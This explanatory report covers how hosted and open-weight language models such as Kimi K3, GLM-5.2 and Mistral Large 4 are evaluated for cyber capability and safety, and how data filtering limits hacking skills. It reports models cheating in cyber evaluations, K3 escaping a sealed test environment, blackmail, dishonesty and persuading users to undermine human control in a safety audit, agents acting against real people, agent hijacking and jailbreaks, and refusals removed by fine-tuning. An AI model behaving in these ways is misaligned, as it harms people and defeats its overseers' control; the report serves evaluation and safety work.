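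A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. When Mei and colleagues simulated this for 10% of requests, two older methods, including a version of Gao and colleagues' test, never caught it with 200 requests. Mei and colleagues' own method feeds each answer back through the claimed model to measure how unlikely each token is under that model. It adjusts for the host's temperature and counts the answers that remain far outside the normal range. It caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But it missed an older release of the same model in some conditions and almost never flagged 4-bit copies of Qwen. The tester also has to run the claimed model, which for K3 takes a large server.

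All these methods depend on the host treating a test like any other request. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could recognise known prompts and send those to the real model. The verifier's requests are public, so they are easy to recognise. Stronger guarantees need the host's help, which a host with something to hide has little reason to give. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a scheme called TOPLOC, in which the host commits to compressed records of the model's activations. A checker can use these records later to detect a change of model, prompt or precision. Another option is special hardware that certifies what it is running.

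### How far scores differ between hosts

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared six hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash with DeepSeek's own service. They repeatedly asked each copy to pick a digit at random, with the odds set in the prompt, and measured how far its choices differed from the probabilities DeepSeek reported. They also ran the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

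| Host | Difference in digit choices | Tasks passed, of 89 | Runs ending in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 48 | 22 |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 45 | 26 |
| Ark | 0.16 | 53 | 14 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 38 | 32 |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 52 | 22 |
| DeepInfra (8-bit) | 0.12 | 46 | 23 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 33 | 48 |

All six hosts differed from DeepSeek by more than chance would explain, but the size of the difference did not predict how many tasks they passed. Aliyun's copy differed the most yet passed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek's, while DigitalOcean's was one of the closest and passed the fewest. Of DigitalOcean's 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, so it may have been running the right weights too slowly. Ark's lead is uncertain because Wu and colleagues repeated 57 of its runs after errors on Ark's side, and because with only 89 tasks, a score near 54% has a standard error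 of about 5 points.

All seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the differences were within the noise. A short question takes one request, while a long task may take dozens, any of which can be slow or fail. A quick multiple-choice test of a host could therefore miss problems that ruin an agent evaluation.

Short tests can also reveal differences between hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics exam 32 times on each host of gpt-oss-120b and found surprisingly large gaps. A blog post by ndurner, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports that Amazon's service scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond and that hosts' scores later improved. OpenAI published gpt-oss only in 4 bits, so software or settings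 seem a more likely cause of the gaps than extra rounding.

### Getting usable results from a host

Researchers often reach hosts through OpenRouter, a service that can pass successive requests to different companies. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) fixed one host for each run of the DeepSeek and Qwen models and turned off automatic switching. It used two hosts per model, ran every scenario ten times on each and reported the hosts separately. If the two hosts agree, a fault at one of them is less likely to explain the result. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) provides a log showing which host answered each call, and it excluded hosts that allowed only short answers.

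It also helps to record the date, the stated precision, the sampling settings, the output limit and every error or retry. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten repeated simulations, which required more than these records. The researchers therefore ran the model themselves and identified its files by digest, a short code that changes if any part of a file does. They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash through its API only once and did not claim that the result would repeat.

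Checking a sample against the published weights is a reasonable compromise. A test like Gao and colleagues' needs about 250 reference answers of 50 tokens each. K3 on a rented server could generate those 12,500 tokens in about two minutes, though downloading and loading the model would take hours. One laboratory could do this and publish the answers, so others could test their hosts without renting a server. Dishonest hosts would eventually learn the prompts, but the sample would still catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common.

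A hosted evaluation can show how one service behaved on particular dates. Hosting faults usually make a model worse, so if the service completes a difficult task, the released weights probably can too, unless the host has substituted a stronger model. A failure is much weaker evidence about the weights, because a timeout, a bad template or a low output limit could have caused it. Refusals are even harder to interpret, because the host may have added a filter or safety instruction that people who download the weights can leave out.

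## The British and American government tests of Kimi K3

The first government assessment of Kimi K3 used a hosted copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published it on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. The assessment covers only the model's ability to attack computer systems. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) that they had rated in June as the strongest open-weight model for such work. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a whole company network in one of ten attempts.

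### What access the testers had

The assessment doesn't name the service the institutes used, but it was almost certainly Moonshot's, since no other company offered K3 at that point. They may have used it as ordinary customers or by arrangement. The institutes write that K3's "hosting setup" limited them to a selective set of tests, but they don't explain how. One possible reason is confidentiality, because a host can read every prompt and both institutes keep some of their tests private.

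CAISI normally combines several benchmarks into one cyber score, but because of the restriction, K3's score rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the others. A few days earlier, AISI had promised in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were released.

### Two tests of attacking ability

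The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 16 possible milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and defines the score as the percentage of available milestones the model reaches across all the flaws.

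The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work through a 32-step attack, using at most 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model could run code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
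| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | none reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact ExploitBench scores and notes that the institutes did not name the American models. The choice of American models matters a good deal because their scores vary widely. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave scores on the same benchmark of 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The set-up may have differed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that report and 24.4% in the later one. Even so, K3 seems to have been much closer to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both on public sale, than to the unnamed leaders.

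K3 averaged 17 steps, about half of those in a full attack, but TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and demand more specialist knowledge. According to the British institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. On this test, K3 therefore performed roughly as well as the best American models had five months before.

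One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce it. It does prove that K3 can complete the attack, and an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the goal, so the test is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-defended companies.

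Cheating is another possible source of error. Two days before the K3 results, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The K3 assessment doesn't say whether the testers checked for cheating.

### Safeguards on and off

Developers of closed models can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers. CAISI calls these system-level safeguards, as opposed to the refusals that a developer trains into the model. The institutes tested the American models with the system-level safeguards turned off. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

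This makes the comparison a fair guide to the models' capabilities but a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker could get out of them, because the public can use the American models only with the filters on. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports October scores for models as their developers offer them. On one end-to-end cyber test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, and both had declined some tasks. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79%. The two low scores reflect the filters, and K3 was not in that comparison, but the results show that the order can reverse when the safeguards are on.

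K3's own scores may also be too low. Four days later, anyone with enough hardware could retrain it for attacks, but the institutes tested only the model as Moonshot served it. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b in this way, the model's cyber skills hardly improved, but K3 is a much stronger starting model. AISI says its tests probably slightly underestimate open-weight models in general, because it did not tune its set-up to them.

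K3 came closer to leading models on general benchmarks than on these attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests an explanation based on US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks. The explanation depends on the accusation being true, and the government tests can't confirm it, because a model that simply had less training in exploit development would get the same scores.

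### CAISI's earlier tests of open models

CAISI had run the weights of other models itself. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented cloud servers. It avoided the APIs of Z.ai and other hosts, warning that they might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards.

| Model tested | Date published | How CAISI ran it | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 | September 2025 | not stated in the announcement | 19 benchmarks covering ability, cost, security and censorship |
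| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | not stated in the summary | 8 benchmarks of ability, plus censorship in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | its own cloud servers, with H200s and B200s | 9 benchmarks of ability, plus cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | its own cloud servers, with H200s, B200s and B300s, at 8 bits | 9 benchmarks of ability, plus security and safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | hosted copy | 2 cyber tests, with AISI |

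CAISI therefore had B300s available in July, and eight are just enough to hold K3, so hardware is unlikely to have limited the test.

Running the weights also let CAISI check its set-up. It chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because that appeared to be the one Z.ai served to customers. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks before trusting its own. The check was useful because GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

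CAISI turns its benchmark results into one score with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model gets a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty, and the odds that a model solves a task depend on the difference between them. For two models attempting the same task,

ratio of their odds of success = 10^(difference in score ÷ 400)

CAISI (2026) scores V4-Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4-Pro's, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI also measures the gap in time, by comparing V4-Pro's release date with that of an American model with a similar score. That model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable because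 CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on.

The security tests matter as much to people who build products on these models as to attackers. In agent hijacking, someone plants instructions in an email or document, hoping an AI agent will follow them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. That model also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better, resisting all 31 public hijacking attacks and refusing most openly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that came without a stated malicious purpose.

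All these safeguard tests used only prompts, and CAISI didn't test any version of the model with its refusals removed. CAISI had the weights but used them mainly to run the model in private. Its reports don't describe any retraining or inspection of activations, both of which require the weights.

CAISI also has a political task. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI's results have not all favoured American companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, and reported that it was heavily censored in Chinese but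 little censored in English.

### How far open models trail

In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The 7-month estimate comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

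CAISI's results seem to conflict with the British ones because the two institutes measured different things. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarise CAISI's May evaluation as showing a gap that grows over time. The eight-month gap CAISI reported covers five subjects, compares Chinese models with American ones, and predates GLM-5.2. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2's cyber ability alone, it also found the model level with Opus 4.6.

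A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. K3 was about five months behind on the network attack, but in that time the best American models improved from 16 steps to 28.5. AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The gap is narrower for anyone on a budget, because the open-weight models cost less to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was by far the weakest of them at this task, but a user could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

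### After the weights came out

As of 25 November, AISI's list of publications includes no test of K3's downloaded weights or of any open-weight language model released in the autumn, though it does include a test of the closed model GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent part of the autumn making its test environment more secure after an incident in its cyber testing in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. That may have delayed other work.

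NIST did assess GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August after a two-week delay for safety testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic's tests fit that estimate. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. If that was the April version of Mythos, an open-weight model nearly matched it on at least one test within about four months. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test.

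Evaluators outside government mostly tested K3 through hosting services. In October, Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 44 on a newer version of its general index, at a cost of about $2 per task. The most detailed safety study, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), was the work of a single auditor and compared Moonshot's own service with a copy of the released weights hosted by Together AI.

| Test | Moonshot's service, with reasoning | Together AI's copy, without reasoning |
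|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty score, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |

Moonshot's filter caused most of the refusals in the last row by returning empty replies. The other differences are harder to explain because the two set-ups differed in host, filter and reasoning. Running K3 with reasoning but no filter would have helped separate the causes. K3 also often wrote that it was being tested (in 91% of the blackmail runs on Together AI's copy), so its behaviour there may not match its behaviour in real use. The audit is most useful as a warning that a single safety score for K3 means little without the settings used to produce it.

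The security firm Frontier Security found that K3 could escape a sealed test environment from AISI, though the model did not try to breach other companies' websites, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

By November some open models were beating closed ones on practical tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial in which the Israeli firm A Security tested models on newly built websites, each with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. The closed models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash but none from Anthropic. The costs left out parts of a full scan.

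### Evaluators inside the closed companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside American developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Access | Who can have it | Scope | Control over publication |
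|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, such as K3's | anyone with the hardware | the model itself, but no internal records | none by the developer |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | six METR staff | similar to an employee's | no veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | four organisations | agreed separately with each | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |

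Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. Still, these terms are better than METR's when it reviewed the gpt-oss study and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows what such access can add. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody could have learned this from model weights, and readers can't check it because the examples are still secret.

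### Open weights or negotiated access

The case for open weights is that testers don't have to depend on the developer. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, and Z.ai couldn't watch the tests or edit the report. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same file and repeat the tests. Testers of a closed model need the company's continued consent. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key during the K3 audit because some of the test questions concerned dangerous biology. Agarwal was using OpenAI's models only for comparison and to grade answers and, like most independent researchers, had no special agreement with the company.

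However, an evaluator who waits for the weights is too late to influence the release. METR can report a problem while Anthropic can still fix, restrict or withdraw the model, whereas a serious finding about K3 after 27 July could only warn people. Embedded evaluators can also examine monitoring, filters, internal incidents and other things surrounding a model, and much of a closed model's safety depends on these. Even the government comparison required the developers' cooperation, because only they could supply the American models with their filters turned off.

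The right to inspect a model is also of little use to people who can't run it. In principle, anyone may study K3 more freely than METR may study Claude, but the main published safety audit of K3 used two hosted copies. Open weights probably allow better independent evaluation of models that fit on one server, because many groups can check one another's work. For a model of K3's size, a few well-placed people inside the company are likely to learn more, as long as they can publish unwelcome findings.

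A developer of open models could give evaluators the weights privately before publishing them, with enough time to retrain the model and look for the worst case. Once the weights were published, the public could check the evaluators' findings. Moonshot had eleven days to do this. The hosting companies that were ready on release day had presumably received the files early, but the two government institutes evidently had not.

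## Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: a hosted preview before the weights

In October 2026 the French company Mistral and Moonshot AI each sold a very large model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3 in July. This time both also took steps to address hacking. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October, let security firms and state authorities test a less restricted version, and released the weights 23 days after the preview opened. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, launched the model on 23 October, and released the weights 12 days later.

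Outside testing can influence a release only before the weights are released. Filtering the training data might keep a model less useful to attackers even after they download it.

### Two versions of the preview

From 6 October anyone could use Mistral Large 4 through Mistral's API. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that the company monitored this access and automatically blocked malicious requests, especially those about hacking. Mistral gave leading security firms and state authorities a second, private API so they could examine the model's hacking abilities more closely before the public release. Mistral describes their version as "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". That could mean the same weights with the filters off, or a copy with some extra tuning.

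Offering a less restricted version made sense because a hosted model's filters do not come with the download. Tests of the public preview measured the model and its filters together. The private version was closer to what an attacker would get on release day.

But an API does not normally let testers retrain the model to find its worst-case behavior, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Mistral protected itself against an early leak by keeping the weights on its own computers, but this made the test weaker.

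### What the testers reported

Most of the published results are about how useful the model is. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the government, tried it on an internal benchmark for finding security flaws in source code. In a statement Mistral published with the weights, the firm says the model found about as large a share of the flaws as other leading models, at an attractive cost. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. These testers asked for more control over how long the model thinks, and Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes.

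Mistral also published refusal rates for harmful hacking-related requests from three public test sets. The preview refused 95% and the released model 96.6%, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These rates give little idea of how Mistral's model would behave after an attacker had trained the refusals away, which took OpenAI little effort with gpt-oss.

None of this shows how much the model would help someone attack a real system, which is the most important thing to know before a release. The state authorities may have studied that and reported to Mistral in private. Mistral has not named the authorities, and their findings are not public.

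Mistral still held the weights during security testing, so it could have cancelled their release after a bad result. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* says the weights would follow once the tests were complete, but Mistral's own announcement was less conditional and promised them by the end of the month while testing went on. Backing out would have been hard. Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight* notes that the company had raised €3 billion less than a month earlier. A French minister had also publicly praised the model. Mistral had made open weights a selling point, and Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, told Journal du Net that they guarantee that nobody can cut off access to the model. The company also had no published rule about which results would count as too dangerous, which would have made it even harder to cancel.

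A worrying result could more plausibly have changed what Mistral released. The company did withhold one version from general release. Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 s'ouvre à tous, Orange en fait une arme cyber* (2026) reports that this version, tuned for advanced security work, is available only to vetted partners under contract, who may test only systems they own or have permission to attack. One partner, the French security company Orange Cyberdefense, plans to use it for authorised break-in tests and for investigating attacks, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité*.

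Withholding the variant denies attackers a finished tool, but they can fine-tune the public weights for similar skills. The restriction is more effective if much of the variant's skill came from data and expertise that only Mistral and its partners have.

### Three more weeks of training

Mistral kept training the model throughout the preview. It said in October that the reinforcement learning run was "still in flight", and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* noted that the preview version was not quite final. The weights released on 29 October had undergone three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

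| Test | Preview, 6 October | Released weights, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks on a computer's command line | 28% | 41% |
| Coding Agent Index, average of three coding tests | 49.8% | 48% |
| Cyber Index, finding and fixing security flaws | 50% | 51% |
| CyberGym-E2E, one part of the Cyber Index | 82% | 79% |
| Refusal of harmful hacking requests | 95% | 97% |

The index scores come from Artificial Analysis. The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Terminal-Bench is one of the three tests in the Coding Agent Index. The preview scored 28.3% on it and 61.7% and 59.4% on the other two, and its index score of 49.8% is the plain average. If the released model's 48% was calculated the same way, its scores on the other two tests must average about 51.5%, down from 60.6%. Either the model got worse at those tests while it improved on Terminal-Bench, or the test set-up changed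 between the two measurements. A changed set-up seems more likely, because Artificial Analysis had measured the preview privately, before launching its testing software.

Set-ups affect the Terminal-Bench score too. Tom's Hardware reported that Artificial Analysis's chart gave the preview 27%. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* lists 22.7% for the preview and 17.2% for Kimi K3, while Mistral's chart gives K3 21%. Differences of 4 to 6 points between sources are therefore normal. They can't fully explain the 13-point rise, so the extra training probably made the model considerably better at working through a command line.

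The outsiders who published results in early October, including Artificial Analysis and Journal du Net, had all examined the preview checkpoint. Artificial Analysis later tested the released version. The security firms began with the October preview. Mistral says it worked with them from then until the release, but doesn't say whether they received newer checkpoints. Booz Allen doesn't specify a version in its statement.

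This may not matter much for finding and fixing flaws, since the Cyber Index hardly changed. It matters more for long attacks on a network, which depend on planning and on using a command line for hours, much as Terminal-Bench tasks do. A tester who saw the preview fail at such an attack in the first week of October could not assume that the released model would fail too.

Mistral could have avoided the problem by freezing the model a week or two before release and giving the testers that exact checkpoint. It would then have had to give up some of the improvement or release the model later.

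### Who can run Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 to 52 billion active depending on the source. Mistral released a quantized version that runs on four NVIDIA B200 or B300 accelerators. Renting four B300s at the median price costs about $790 a day, half as much as renting the eight that Kimi K3 needs. At 4.25 bits per weight, the parameters would take about 560 GB, which would just fit on an older server with eight 80 GB chips. A well-equipped university could therefore study this model on one machine.

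Mistral uses a modified MIT licence, according to Le Café du Geek. Anyone may use, alter and commercialise the model, but a company that sells access to it as a service has to negotiate a separate licence.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking lessons

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3. The new model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, so its hardware requirements should be similar. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot replaced some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation and gave the model a large additional round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

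During this work Moonshot found that hacking material had unintentionally got into the training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the material was in both the texts used for mid-training, a stage between the main training run and the final tuning, and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the general programming material. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express notes that a week earlier China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

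To measure the effect, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. On xdev-bench-hard, an unpublished internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version 90.5%. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often but still solved about four in five problems.

Moonshot released the weights on schedule. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they appeared on Hugging Face on Wednesday 4 November, and IT之家 confirmed the release when it was already 5 November in Beijing. IT之家 lists the same scores for the downloadable model as Moonshot gave for the hosted one in October. This suggests that Moonshot did not train the model further in between, although it may have reused the October table of scores.

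| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 (open) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October weights (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | not listed | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | not listed | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| xdev-bench-hard | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | not listed | not listed |

By these figures Moonshot kept to its stated aim, because the closed models are clearly ahead. The best argument for the filtering is in the last row. DeepSeek's October weights, which anyone could already download, scored 85.7. The filtered K3.1 Pro scored lower, while the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek by almost five points and possibly become the strongest open-weight model on this test.

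But the "absolute frontier" is a lenient standard, because an attacker who wants a model without filters has to choose among the open ones. K3.1 Pro scores higher on ExploitBench and ExploitGym than GLM-5.3, which NIST had called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

K3.1 Pro is also much more capable than K3. The Indian Express reports that it outperformed K3 on Moonshot's internal test, but doesn't give K3's score. On ExploitBench, the British and American government institutes measured K3 at 32.2% in July. Moonshot reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, close to the 76.2% that the institutes reported for the leading American models. Differences in set-up may account for part of the increase, but probably not most of it. Moonshot's filtering limited how much K3.1 Pro's hacking ability grew, but didn't make the model safer than K3.

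### Why missing knowledge is harder to undo than a refusal

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Near the end of training, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, using relatively few examples. The model learns to withhold the dangerous knowledge, but that knowledge stays in the weights. With a little more training, an attacker can teach the model to answer again, even without knowing anything about the subject.

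Filtering happens earlier. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns the subject well. An attacker who wants that ability has to find suitable text, which takes some expertise, and then teach the model the subject from the beginning.

It is hard to decide what to remove. A strict filter also discards harmless biology or ordinary security advice, while a lax one leaves enough copies of the targeted facts for the model to learn them anyway. The filter also has to recognise those facts whether they appear in a paper, a lecture or an exam question.

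In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered or unfiltered data. Their filter first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, which takes little computation, and then used a trained classifier to judge the documents the list had flagged. This added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the dangerous material and no worse on unrelated subjects.

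To simulate an attack, the team then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge, or block its use, after training.

Retraining can still restore filtered knowledge, since a model can learn a missing subject in the same way as any other. What filtering changes is the amount of text and computing the attacker needs. The computing, at least, was modest in this experiment. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion parameters come to

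6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second, less than half its rated speed, would finish in about nine hours. The experiment is good evidence about what an attacker could do with a rented chip and a weekend. It is much weaker evidence about a government or a well-funded group, which could collect more text and train for weeks.

*Deep Ignorance* also reports a way around the filter that needs no training. The filtered models could use the missing information when the team put it into the prompt, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences.

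OpenAI's partial filter for gpt-oss removed about half of several biology datasets, but it seems to have achieved little. Half of a large dataset probably still contains most of its facts at least once.

### How far the evidence applies to K3.1 Pro

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before pretraining their models. Moonshot started from K3, which was already pretrained, and filtered only the data used after that. K3 had already learned enough about hacking to complete a simulated network attack. Further training on other subjects may have weakened that knowledge, but nothing removed it from the weights.

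Making a biological weapon depends largely on specialist knowledge that a model either has or lacks, whereas breaking into software draws heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, guessing at a fault and testing the guess. Moonshot deliberately kept and improved those skills. In Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions with AI agents, K3 was rated 4.5% below the average model for running commands reliably, and K3.1 Pro was rated 7.9% above it. An agent that makes fewer mistakes at the command line is better at both repairing and attacking software. This overlap may be why the filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by less than ten points.

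Such agents can usually search the web too, so a model whose training data didn't cover a particular type of flaw can look up a description of it during a task.

Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro as released, without first retraining it as an attacker might. A useful follow-up would fine-tune the model on hacking exercises and record how much training it takes to raise its score from 81.0% to 90.5%. A determined group could probably close that gap, because it is small, the model still has the underlying skills, and security competitions supply plenty of exercises. The model's size, which also makes K3 hard to retrain, is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the gap itself.

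A filter that makes K3.1 Pro worse at exploiting flaws probably also makes it a little less useful to defenders. Mistral argues that protecting software often begins with proving that a flaw is real, which means writing an attack, and that several leading closed models refuse to do this. Mistral trained its model to exploit flaws and relied on refusals to stop malicious users from using that skill, while Moonshot gave up some of the skill.

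### What a few weeks can buy

A hosted preview makes a release safer through testing only if somebody finds a problem and the developer acts on it. Roughly,

chance that testing prevents a bad release = chance of a serious problem × chance that testers find it in time × chance that the developer then changes its plans

With made-up values of 10%, 50% and 50%, the result is 2.5%, which could be well worth a three-week wait if the possible harm is large. If the developer would publish the same weights whatever the testers reported, the result is zero.

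How much they can find depends on the kind of test. UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber tests of Kimi K3 a week after the hosted launch, so even 11 days was enough for a limited assessment. A retraining study like OpenAI's takes longer and requires the weights. For that study, METR had to leave out suggestions that would have taken more than 14 business days.

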